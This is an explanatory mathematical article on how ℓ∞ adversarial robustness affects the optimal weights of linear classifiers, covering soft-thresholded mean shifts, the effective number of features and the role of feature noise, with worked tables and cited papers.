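# How ℓ∞ robustness distributes weight across the features of a linear classifier, and the role of dimension and feature noise

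## Linear classifiers and what an ℓ∞ perturbation costs them

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight, adding the results and checking the sign of the total. Logistic regression works this way, and so do many spam filters, which add up points for the words in an email. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to push the total to the wrong side of zero. The damage an attacker can do depends on how the classifier distributes its weight over the features, so two classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary inputs can differ greatly in their accuracy on perturbed ones.

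An ℓ∞ perturbation with budget ε can change all the features at once, each by at most ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates this kind of perturbation by the limited precision of measurements. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when each pixel changes by less than that.

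Common advice for defending linear classifiers is to spread the weight evenly over many features. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, trace this advice to earlier work on evading classifiers such as spam filters, and call it heuristic because nobody had worked out when it is right. The intuition is that even weights force the attacker to alter more features. That may be a good argument against an attacker who can alter only a few. But an ℓ∞ attacker alters every feature anyway, so if spreading the weight helps against ℓ∞ attacks, it must be for another reason.

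### The Gaussian two-class model

A linear classifier has weights w = (w₁, …, w_d) and takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d). It computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d and predicts the sign of that score. The correct label y is +1 or −1, so the margin y(w·x) is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

To say anything about errors we need a model of the data. The simplest useful one draws the label by a fair coin toss and then sets each feature to

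x_i = yμ_i + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_i and independent from feature to feature. The number μ_i is the mean shift of feature i: how far its average lies from zero in the direction of the label. The two class averages are therefore 2|μ_i| apart. The number σ_i is the feature noise. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used this model with the same σ for every feature, and so did Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, who also allowed one class to be more common than the other.

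A classifier's standard error is the share of unperturbed inputs it gets wrong, and its robust error is the share it gets wrong after the worst allowed perturbation. The two are equal at ε = 0. Schmidt and colleagues remark that a classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of 50%, because no perturbation can change its answer and the answer is right half the time. Other classifiers can have robust errors above 50%, which makes them less accurate under the worst allowed perturbation than one that ignores its input.

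In this model the margin is itself Gaussian. Its mean is w·μ and its standard deviation is

s = √(w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d²),

so the standard error is Φ(−w·μ/s), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies w·μ and s by ten alike and leaves every answer as it was. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

### Two ways for a feature to be weak

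Most of the confusion about robust weights arises because a "weak" feature can mean two different things, and people often don't say which they mean.

A classifier that uses a single feature with mean shift μ > 0 and noise σ has standard error Φ(−μ/σ). An attacker can move the feature by ε against the label, which lowers its mean shift to μ − ε, so the robust error is Φ(−(μ − ε)/σ). The robust error can be high because μ/σ is low. Such a feature is noisy and predicts the label poorly even without an attack. The robust error can also be high because μ is small compared with ε. This kind of feature, called a small-shift feature, may still predict the label very well on ordinary data. The worked values below use ε = 0.1.

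| Feature | Mean shift μ | Noise σ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, clean | 0.05 | 0.01 | below 0.001% | above 99.999% |
| Large shift, noisy | 1 | 2 | 30.9% | 32.6% |
| Small shift, noisy | 0.05 | 1 | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The low-noise feature with a small shift is almost perfect without an attack but almost always wrong under one. The noisy feature with a large shift has mediocre accuracy, which the attack barely changes. The ratio μ/σ, which is 5 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, does not predict this difference.

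*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a similar general result. If the averages of the two classes are close together, any linear classifier with low error on ordinary data is easy to fool with small perturbations. The result measures perturbations by Euclidean distance, so its exact numbers do not carry over to ℓ∞ perturbations, but in both cases the distance between the class averages limits how robust an accurate classifier can be.

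### The worst perturbation, step by step

With many features the attacker has to decide how to move each one, and we need a way to measure the size of a weight vector. Three norms are in common use. For the weights w = (2, −1, 2):

- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, ‖w‖₁ = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5;
- the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, ‖w‖₂ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, ‖w‖∞ = 2.

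Now let the attacker add δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) to the input, with every |δ_i| ≤ ε. In other words, δ has an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. The margin becomes

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w₁δ₁ + … + y w_dδ_d.

The attacker wants this to be as small as possible. Because the budget applies to each feature separately, spending it on one feature leaves just as much for the others, and the attacker can minimise each term y w_iδ_i without looking at the rest. The smallest value that such a term can take is −ε|w_i|. The attacker gets it by moving feature i the full distance against its weight and against the label:

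δ_i = −ε · y · sign(w_i).

In total, this perturbation lowers the margin by ε|w₁| + … + ε|w_d| = ε‖w‖₁, the most that any allowed perturbation can lower it.

For w = (2, −1, 2), a true label of +1 and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The input (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has score 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, to 0.1, so the input is still classified correctly. At ε = 0.15 the score falls by 0.75, to −0.15, and the input is misclassified. The score reaches zero when ε equals the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which here is 0.6/5 = 0.12.

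The worst perturbation depends on the label but not on x, so it is the same for every input of a class. This property is specific to linear scores.

The ℓ1 norm appears here because it is the dual norm of ℓ∞. The dual norm of a weight vector is the largest change in score that an attack of unit size in the original norm can cause (*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, 2021). For any norm, the margin falls by ε times the dual norm, and *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) has a short proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the ℓ∞ case from Hölder's inequality, which bounds w·δ by ‖w‖₁ times ‖δ‖∞. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε would lower the margin by ε‖w‖₂, or 3ε in the example. If the budget instead limited the sum of the absolute changes, the margin would fall by ε‖w‖∞, or 2ε, because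 the attacker would do best to put the whole budget on a feature with the largest weight. Of the three cases, only this last one makes even weights the natural defence.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the worst perturbation on a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on the ordinary images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They wrote the fall in the score as εmn, where n is the number of features and m is the average absolute weight, and pointed out that it can grow in proportion to n even though no feature changes by more than ε. The formula is correct, since mn equals ‖w‖₁, but the growth depends on m staying fixed. If a classifier divides the same total weight among more features, m shrinks and the fall in the score stays the same.

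In the Gaussian model the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the mean of the margin and does nothing to its spread. The robust error of a linear classifier is therefore

Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/s).

When all features are equally noisy, s is proportional to ‖w‖₂, and the best weights maximize (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂. Dobriban and colleagues get the same ratio for any attack norm, with the dual norm in place of ‖w‖₁.

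### Splitting one weight over several features

A small test shows which of the formula's three quantities depends on how the weight is spread. We start with one feature that has mean shift μ, noise σ and weight 1. We then replace it with k features that have the same mean shift and noise level, with independent noise, and give each a weight of 1/k.

The mean margin is still k × (1/k) × μ = μ, and the attack still lowers the margin by k × (1/k) × ε = ε. However, the standard deviation of the noise in the score falls from σ to √(k × σ²/k²) = σ/√k.

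An ℓ∞ attack therefore gives no reason either to split a weight among equal features or to keep it on one. Splitting helps only by averaging out the noise, so it would help even without an attacker. The gain disappears if the features have no noise or if they all share the same noise, because averaging k copies of one error does not reduce it.

Less noise reduces the error under attack only if the shift μ is larger than the budget ε. The robust error after splitting is Φ(−√k(μ − ε)/σ), which approaches zero as k grows if μ > ε and 100% if μ < ε. The table uses σ = 1 and ε = 0.5 and compares a shift above the budget with one below it.

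| Number of features k | Standard error, μ = 1 | Robust error, μ = 1 | Standard error, μ = 0.4 | Robust error, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.003% | 84.1% |

Splitting reduces standard error in both cases. With the smaller shift, however, it also averages out the noise that occasionally kept the classifier correct under attack, so the attacker controls the score almost completely.

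*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example of this kind. Its data have one feature, with values +1 and −1, that equals the label with a probability of, say, 95%. Each of d further features has a small mean shift η towards the label and independent noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, each of these small features alone predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift that mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change of 0.06 barely affects the 95% feature, because its values are so much larger.

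Weak features do not always make robustness hard. The features here have small shifts and are noisy relative to those shifts, but only the small shifts are a problem. Averaging already reduces the noise, but it cannot compensate for shifts smaller than the perturbation budget. A feature with a shift of 1 and a noise of 30 would be just as poor a predictor on its own, but it would be safe to pool because its shift exceeds the budget.

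### Splitting among unequal features

Real features are not equal, and then the ℓ1 cost stops being neutral. Suppose each weight has the same sign as its mean shift, as it should. The mean of the margin under attack is then

w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ = |w₁|(|μ₁| − ε) + … + |w_d|(|μ_d| − ε).

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε affects a linear classifier as if it had reduced every mean shift by ε. Shifts of 1.0 and 0.6 differ by a factor of less than two, but at ε = 0.5 they shrink to 0.5 and 0.1, which differ by a factor of five. This makes the case for moving weight to the first feature much stronger. A feature whose shift is below ε contributes negatively, so it should get no weight. For equally noisy features, the best weights are therefore the soft-thresholded shifts, obtained by moving each shift towards zero by ε and setting those smaller than ε to zero.

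*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives an example with two training inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4. The weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that keeps both margins at 1 or more under attack is (4, 0), which puts all the weight on the first feature. In the first input, the second feature equals the budget, so a positive weight b on it would add b/4 to the score and let the attack subtract another b/4, canceling the gain. Without an attack, the smallest weight vector that keeps both margins at 1 or more is (1.6, 0.8), which uses both features. The attack therefore concentrates the weight in this example, which has no noise model that would favor spreading it.

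This is much closer to what statisticians expect of an ℓ1 penalty, which they use because it sets weights to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same effect to explain why saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output depends on each input pixel, have few active pixels after adversarial training. Adversarial training fits the network to the worst allowed perturbation of each training example. The paper argues that this acts as an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient of the output, and it first illustrates the argument with a linear classifier, whose gradient is w.

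### Counting the features in use

To say whether weights are spread or concentrated we need a number. Counting the nonzero weights will not do, because a weight of 0.0001 counts as much as a weight of 1. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, proposed a more stable measure for the same problem in signal processing, under the name numerical sparsity. Applied to weights it gives the effective number of features:

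N_eff = ‖w‖₁² / ‖w‖₂².

The ratio ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and d if all d weights have the same nonzero absolute value. It never exceeds the number of nonzero weights, and equals that number only when they all have the same absolute value. The ratio is 25/9, or about 2.8, for w = (2, −1, 2) and 144/102, or about 1.4, for w = (10, 1, 1). Both vectors have three nonzero weights, but the second behaves much more like a classifier with a single feature.

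He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, scale the absolute weights to sum to 1 and start from their Shannon entropy to derive a family of measures that includes the ratio of the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm. Their main version gives 2.9 and 1.8 for the two vectors above. Demontis and colleagues divide ‖w‖₁ by d times the largest absolute weight, which gives 0.83 and 0.40 out of a maximum of 1. All three measures rank the two vectors in the same order.

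N_eff is preferable here because it already appears in the robust error. If all features have the same noise σ, the noise in the classifier's score is s = σ‖w‖₂ = σ‖w‖₁/√N_eff. This is smaller by a factor of √N_eff than if the same total weight were on a single feature. The splitting test gives the same factor, √k, but requires the weights to be equal.

N_eff also determines how much more the worst perturbation changes the score than a random one typically does. If each feature moves by +ε or −ε at random, the score changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. The worst perturbation changes it by ε‖w‖₁, which is √N_eff times that standard deviation. With equal weights on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor is 28. A classifier with widely spread weights can therefore be very accurate under random noise and still very inaccurate under attack.

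When an attacker can move every feature by up to ε, a linear classifier should put no weight on features whose mean shift is smaller than ε, however little noise they have. It should spread its weight over the other features only as far as averaging out their independent noise makes up for relying on smaller shifts.

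## The optimal weights when every feature is equally noisy

We first assume that the two classes are equally common. When every feature has the same noise σ, the optimal weights under an ℓ∞ attack are exactly the soft-thresholded mean shifts. Increasing the attack budget ε can only concentrate these weights.

### Spreading and small shifts in one formula

With equal noise, the standard deviation of the score is σ‖w‖₂, so the robust error is

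Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/(σ‖w‖₂)).

This assumes that the classifier compares its score with zero. Any other threshold makes one class harder to attack and the other easier. If the mean margin under attack is positive, the extra errors in one class outnumber the errors avoided in the other, so zero is the best threshold. If the mean margin is negative, the classifier does better by always predicting the same class, which has a robust error of 50%.

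The formula becomes easier to read if we separate how widely the weight is spread from which features receive it. Suppose each weight has the same sign as its mean shift, and let m be the average size of the shifts, with each feature counted in proportion to its absolute weight:

m = (|w₁||μ₁| + … + |w_d||μ_d|)/‖w‖₁.

Then w·μ equals m‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is the square root of the effective number of features N_eff, the robust error is

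Φ(−√N_eff · (m − ε)/σ).

Spreading the weight raises √N_eff, but it also lowers m if the extra features have smaller shifts. An attack can change whether spreading is worthwhile. Suppose one classifier uses a single feature with a shift of 1, and another puts equal weights on four features with an average shift of 0.6. The factor √N_eff is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Without an attack, the product √N_eff · (m − ε) is 1 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so spreading the weight is better. At ε = 0.3, the products are 0.7 and 0.6, so using the single feature is better.

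### Why soft-thresholding is optimal

Let t_i be the soft-thresholded shift of feature i. Dobriban and colleagues proved that the weights w = t minimize the robust error among linear classifiers. They credit the result for equally common classes to a lemma by Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) and extend it to classes of unequal size. Their general proof goes through water-filling, a standard problem about dividing a limited resource. For equally common classes there is a shorter route:

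1. Feature i contributes w_iμ_i − ε|w_i| to the mean margin under attack. This is at most |w_i|(|μ_i| − ε), which the feature reaches when its weight has the same sign as its shift.
2. If |μ_i| is no larger than ε, the contribution is at most zero. In every case, then, it is at most |w_i||t_i|.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the products |w_i||t_i| by ‖w‖₂‖t‖₂. The ratio (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂ therefore never exceeds ‖t‖₂.
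4. The choice w = t reaches this bound, because feature i then contributes exactly t_i².

The smallest possible robust error of a linear classifier is therefore Φ(−‖t‖₂/σ), and only weights proportional to t achieve it. If no shift is larger than ε, every t_i is zero and no linear classifier has a robust error below 50%.

A feature with a shift barely above ε still gets some weight, even though it is as noisy as a better feature, because a small weight adds very little noise. Giving an unused feature a small weight v raises the mean margin under attack by v(|μ_i| − ε), but increases the standard deviation of the score only in proportion to v². For small enough v, the gain in margin outweighs the added noise. So the cutoff is exactly ε, and features just above it get small weights.

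The noise σ does not appear in t, so the best weights stay the same if all features become noisier by the same factor, although the robust error rises. This is true even though averaging out noise is the only reason to spread the weight across features. Noise changes the best weights only when it differs between features.

The result also holds for smooth losses used in training, such as the logistic loss, which falls as the margin grows. If we fix ‖w‖₂, the margin under attack has the same spread for every direction of w. Any strictly decreasing loss is therefore smallest on average where the mean margin is largest, which is again at weights proportional to t. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for classifiers with a zero threshold, and for those with an adjustable threshold if the loss is convex or the classes are equally common. So with unlimited data, adversarial training of a logistic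 regression would give weights proportional to the soft-thresholded shifts, but with finite data it has to rely on estimates of the shifts.

### A larger budget makes the weights less equal

Subtracting ε from two unequal shifts raises their ratio, as when shifts of 1.0 and 0.6 shrank to 0.5 and 0.1. This happens to every pair of unequal shifts above ε, and N_eff falls as a result. Suppose k features have shifts larger than ε. Let M be the average size of those k shifts and V their variance, which measures how much the shifts differ from one another and has nothing to do with the noise. Subtracting ε from each shift lowers the average to M − ε and leaves V unchanged. The weights then sum to k(M − ε) and their squares sum to k((M − ε)² + V), so

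N_eff = k/(1 + V/(M − ε)²).

With equally noisy features, a larger ℓ∞ budget never makes the optimal weights more spread out. If the shifts differ, N_eff falls continuously as ε rises, because each feature drops out only when its weight has shrunk to zero.

The exception is when every feature has the same shift μ. Then V is zero, and the best weights are equal at every budget ε below μ and all reach zero at ε = μ. The attack raises the error but doesn't change the best relative weights. However, even a small difference between shifts can make the weights very unequal under attack. Shifts of 0.52 and 0.50 get almost the same weight without an attack, but at ε = 0.49 the first feature gets three times the weight of the second.

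The growing inequality is specific to the ℓ∞ budget. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε lowers the ratio w·μ/‖w‖₂ by ε whatever the weights are. Dobriban and colleagues show that, when the classes are equally common, the best weights then stay proportional to μ and the same classifier minimizes both the standard and the robust error.

### One large shift and a hundred small ones

Consider 101 features with noise σ = 1. One has a shift of 1 and the other hundred have shifts of 0.2.

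At ε = 0.1, the soft-thresholded shifts are 0.9 for the large-shift feature and 0.1 for each of the others. The weights sum to 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.9, and their squares sum to 0.81 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.81. This gives N_eff = 10.9²/1.81, or about 66, and a robust error of Φ(−√1.81) = 8.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets and also lists the ratio of the large-shift feature's weight to each small-shift feature's weight, the weighted average shift m, and the standard error of the same classifier.

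| Budget ε | Weight ratio | N_eff | Average shift m | Robust error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 88 | 0.24 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66 | 0.27 | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.15 | 17 | 35 | 0.32 | 16.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | small shifts unused | 1 | 1.00 | 21.2% | 15.9% |

Each feature adds (|μ_i| − ε)² to ‖t‖₂², which determines the robust error. Without an attack, the hundred small shifts add 100 × 0.04 = 4 and the large one adds 1, so most of the classifier's accuracy comes from the small shifts. At ε = 0.1, the small shifts contribute 1 and the large one 0.81. The contributions are equal at ε = 1/9, or about 0.11, and at ε = 0.15 the small shifts contribute 0.25 and the large one 0.72. Doubling the number of small-shift features would double their contribution at any ε below 0.2 but would add nothing at 0.2 or above.

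Without an attack, the optimal classifier has an N_eff of 88, because spreading the weight over many features averages out their noise. At ε = 0.1 the optimal classifier still uses all 101 features, but its N_eff has fallen to 66. The remaining spread is therefore not evidence that spreading the weight over many weak features improves robustness.

To show how much worse other weights do, the next table gives the robust error for four choices of weights. The "standard weights" are proportional to μ, which is best when there is no attack.

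| Weights | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 101 features | 1.8% | 13.9% | 28.0% | 46.8% |
| Standard weights | 1.3% | 9.7% | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| Large-shift feature only | 15.9% | 18.4% | 19.8% | 21.2% |
| Soft-thresholded shifts | 1.3% | 8.9% | 16.2% | 21.2% |

Equal weights are worse than the standard weights at every budget, and the gap widens as ε grows. Using only the large-shift feature is a poor choice at ε = 0.1 but the best one at ε = 0.2. The standard weights are nearly optimal at ε = 0.1, so changing the classifier helps little against a moderate attack on this data. The choice of weights matters much more once ε is close to the small shifts.

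### Nonlinear classifiers and other class proportions

Dobriban and colleagues state the theorem only for linear classifiers and call the problem without this restriction highly nontrivial. They prove that the best linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers when only one feature has a nonzero shift. They also report that, for equally common classes, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) had already shown that linear classifiers are optimal against a broad family of attacks, including ℓ∞ attacks.

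A nonlinear classifier cannot do better here. The proof uses a method that Dobriban and colleagues attribute to Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020). Suppose an attacker ignores the classifier and moves each feature against its shift by ε, or by |μ_i| if that is smaller. The attacked data then follow the same Gaussian model, with shifts t_i in place of μ_i, and no classifier has an error below Φ(−‖t‖₂/σ) on such data. An attacker who takes the classifier into account can do at least as much damage, so this value is a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier, and the linear classifier with weights t reaches it.

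If one class is more common, the best linear weights are still t and only the threshold moves. With σ = 1 and a share π of positive examples, the classifier should answer +1 when its score exceeds ½ ln((1 − π)/π). The lower-limit argument still holds, because the classifier with this threshold makes as many errors under attack as on data with shifts t, where it is the best possible classifier. So nonlinear classifiers have no advantage here either.

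A fixed threshold matters more when the attack has shrunk the scores. Suppose 20% of examples are positive in the data with one large shift and a hundred small ones, so the threshold is 0.69. Without an attack, the mean score of a positive example is 5, and the classifier misclassifies 2.7% of positive examples. At ε = 0.2, the mean score under attack is only 0.64, below the threshold. The robust error is then 52.6% among positive examples and 4.8% among negative examples, or 14.4% overall.

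Dobriban and colleagues also treat a third class whose average lies halfway between the other two, at zero. Their classifiers compare a linear score with two thresholds and predict the middle class when the score falls between them. The best of these either ignores the middle class and soft-thresholds the shifts at ε as before, or keeps the middle class and soft-thresholds at 2ε. Neighboring class averages are now |μ_i| apart instead of 2|μ_i|, so a feature needs twice the shift to keep them apart under attack. In the example, a classifier that separates all three classes would drop the hundred small-shift features at ε = 0.1, while the two-class optimum still uses all of them.

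### Small shifts that attackers strengthen or reverse

Two papers on tampering with training data work out the optimal weights in special cases, and in both the weights depend heavily on whether a feature's shift is above or below the budget. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who slightly changes the training inputs, but keeps their labels correct, to make the resulting classifier do badly on ordinary data. The clean data have one feature with a shift of 1 and d features with a small shift η, all equally noisy. The attacker can move each feature by up to 2η, and either reverses the small shifts from η to −η or strengthens them to 3η. The defender then chooses the linear classifier with the lowest robust error on the tampered data, also for a budget of 2η.

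The reversed shifts have size η, which is less than the budget, so the best robust classifier gives those features zero weight. The strengthened shifts exceed the budget by η, and the best robust weights are (1 − 2η, η, …, η), all positive. Tao and colleagues prove both results by contradiction, and the results agree with soft-thresholding.

With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000, ordinary training on the reversed data gives a classifier that is wrong on 50% of clean examples. The robust classifier ignores the reversed small-shift features and is wrong on 15.9%. On the strengthened data, ordinary training relies too much on the small-shift features and is wrong on 10.3%. The robust classifier keeps these features at a reduced weight and is wrong on 7.9%, which matches the best possible classifier on clean data to one decimal place. Subtracting the budget of 2η from the strengthened shifts restores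 the original η, so robust training almost exactly undoes the tampering.

An attacker can exploit the same subtraction. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers tampering meant to leave the defender with a classifier that is easy to attack. The clean data are of the same kind, but the attacker now moves every feature by ε, including the one with the large shift. The table gives the shifts in the tampered data, the defender's budget, and the best robust weights up to scale.

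| Tampering | Large shift | Small shifts | Defender's budget | Best robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the label | 1 − ε | η − ε | ε | (1, 0, …, 0) |
| Towards the label | 1 + ε | η + ε | ε | (1, η, …, η) |
| Towards the label | 1 + ε | η + ε | ε + η | (1, 0, …, 0) |

The first row requires ε to be at least η/2 and less than 1/2, so that the small shifts end up no larger than the budget and the large shift stays above it. In the second row, the defender's subtraction exactly cancels the tampering. The result is the best classifier for clean data without an attack, so the robust training produces no robustness.

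Under an attack of size ε, with η = 0.01, ε = 0.02, σ = 1/3 and d = 30,000, this classifier is right on only about 0.1% of test inputs. A classifier that used only the large-shift feature would be right on 99.8%.

The defender needs a budget of ε + η, or 0.03 here, to remove the small-shift features completely. Tao and colleagues prove that any lower budget leaves positive weight on all of them. But the weights shrink steadily as the budget rises, and most of the protection comes before they reach zero. A budget of 0.025 raises the accuracy under attack from 0.1% to about 12%, and a budget of 0.029 raises it to about 98%, although all 30,000 small-shift features still have positive weight.

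## How feature noise changes the weights

When all features are equally noisy, the best weights do not depend on the noise level σ, so a classifier should spread its weight just as widely when the noise is low as when it is high. The table shows this for the data with one shift of 1 and a hundred shifts of 0.2, with ε fixed at 0.1 and only σ varying.

| Noise σ | N_eff of the best weights | Robust error, best weights | Robust error, large-shift feature only |
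|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 66 | 8.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 66 | 25.1% | 32.6% |

The noise affects how many errors the classifier makes and how much it gains from averaging, but N_eff stays at 66. The best weights are the same even at σ = 0.01, where a classifier using only the large-shift feature would make almost no errors.

The noise σ only divides the ratio that the best weights maximize, so Dobriban and colleagues can set σ = 1 "by scaling" without losing generality.

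Noise can therefore change the relative weights only if it differs between features or if the features share some of it.

### Dividing by the variance

Suppose the noise is still independent, but feature i has its own standard deviation σ_i. The attack lowers the mean margin exactly as before, and only the standard deviation of the score changes, to s = √(w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d²). The proof for equal noise needs one extra step:

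1. The mean margin under attack is at most |w₁||t₁| + … + |w_d||t_d|, where t_i is the soft-thresholded shift.
2. Each term |w_i||t_i| equals σ_i|w_i| times |t_i|/σ_i.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most s times √(t₁²/σ₁² + … + t_d²/σ_d²).
4. The two sides are equal when σ_iw_i is proportional to t_i/σ_i.

The best weights are therefore

w_i = t_i/σ_i²,

up to a common factor, and the smallest robust error is Φ(−√(t₁²/σ₁² + … + t_d²/σ_d²)).

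Statisticians use the same division by the variance when they average measurements of unequal precision. Here it comes after the thresholding, so whether the classifier uses a feature still depends only on whether its shift exceeds ε. The weight of a used feature depends on both its remaining shift and its noise. At ε = 0.2, a feature with a shift of 0.21 and noise of 50 gets a very small but nonzero weight.

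### When robustness does spread the weight

A classifier might have one feature with a shift of 0.2 and noise of 0.02, and a hundred features each with a shift of 1 and noise of 2. The low-noise feature's average is ten standard deviations from zero, so it is almost never wrong without an attack. Each noisy feature alone is wrong 30.9% of the time.

Without an attack, the best weights are 0.2/0.02² = 500 for the low-noise feature and 1/2² = 0.25 for each of the others. This gives N_eff = 525²/250,006, or about 1.1, so the classifier relies almost entirely on one feature. At ε = 0.4 the attack more than reverses that feature's shift. The mean margin becomes

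500 × (0.2 − 0.4) + 100 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) = −85,

and the standard deviation of the score is only 11.2. The classifier fails on almost every input.

The best robust weights at ε = 0.4 are zero for the low-noise feature and 0.6/4 = 0.15 for each noisy one. N_eff is then 100, and the robust error is Φ(−√(100 × 0.6²/2²)) = Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. The classifier weights the hundred noisy features equally, and each alone would be wrong 38.2% of the time under the same attack.

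| Budget ε | N_eff of the best weights | Robust error, best weights | Robust error, standard weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | below 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 0.19 | 3.3 | 0.002% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.003% | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.13% | above 99.999% |

Almost all of the spreading of weight happens just before ε reaches 0.2. Dividing by the variance favors the low-noise feature over a noisy one by a factor of 10,000, so even at ε = 0.19, when its remaining shift is only 0.01, it gets more than a hundred times the weight of a noisy feature.

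Here ℓ∞ robustness does spread weight over many individually poor predictors. The attack removes the one low-noise feature, whose shift is small, and the classifier then has to average out the noise in the remaining features. The attack itself does not reward the spreading, since a standard classifier trained without the low-noise feature would use the same equal weights.

Whether an attack spreads or concentrates the weight depends on which features had the large weights to begin with. For two features with shifts above ε, the ratio of the best weights is

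w₁/w₂ = (|μ₁| − ε)/(|μ₂| − ε) × σ₂²/σ₁².

Raising ε always changes this ratio in favor of the feature with the larger shift. If that feature already has the larger weight, the weights become less equal, as always happens when the noise is equal. If the feature with the smaller shift has the larger weight because it is less noisy, the weights become more equal, at least until the other feature's weight exceeds it.

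So an ℓ∞ attack spreads weight across features only if low-noise features with small shifts dominate the standard classifier and many noisier features with large shifts can replace them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give definitions that separate the two kinds of feature. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, and call it useful if its average product with the label is positive. It is robustly useful if this average is still positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each input. In the example, the low-noise feature has a usefulness of 0.995, which an attack with ε = 0.4 turns into −0.995, so it is what they call a useful, non-robust feature. Each noisy feature has a usefulness of only 0.45, but this stays positive under the same attack, at 0.27.

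### The result depends on the units

The increase in N_eff from 1.1 to 100 is so large partly because of the units. If we divide feature i by σ_i, its weight must become σ_iw_i to keep the score the same. The standard weights of 500 and 0.25 then become 10 and 0.5, and their N_eff becomes (10 + 50)²/(100 + 25) = 28.8. The robust classifier's N_eff is 100 in either case, because the features it uses all have the same noise.

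The second way of counting better describes how much noise the classifier averages out, because the formula that links N_eff to the noise in the score assumes equally noisy features. It also describes the standard classifier more fairly. Without an attack, the low-noise feature supplies 100 of the 125 units of that classifier's mean score, whereas an N_eff of 1.1 suggests that it supplies nearly all of them.

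An attack can spread the weight by one count and concentrate it by the other. Suppose two features have shifts of 3 and 1 and noise of 2 and 1. As ε rises from 0 to 0.2, the best weights go from (0.75, 1) to (0.7, 0.8), and N_eff rises from 1.96 to 1.99. In noise-standardized units, the same weights go from (1.5, 1) to (1.4, 0.8), and N_eff falls from 1.92 to 1.86. The changes are small, but they show that anyone claiming an attack spreads the weight needs to specify the units.

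Units matter even more for the attack, because the effect of a budget of ε for every feature depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose we standardize the noise first and then allow each standardized feature to move by 0.4. In the original units, the attacker can move the low-noise feature by only 0.008, but each noisy feature by 0.8. Thresholding reduces the standardized shifts from 10 and 0.5 to 9.6 and 0.1, and N_eff falls from 28.8 to 4.1. This attack therefore concentrates the weight, whereas the earlier one spread it with the same data and the same budget of 0.4.

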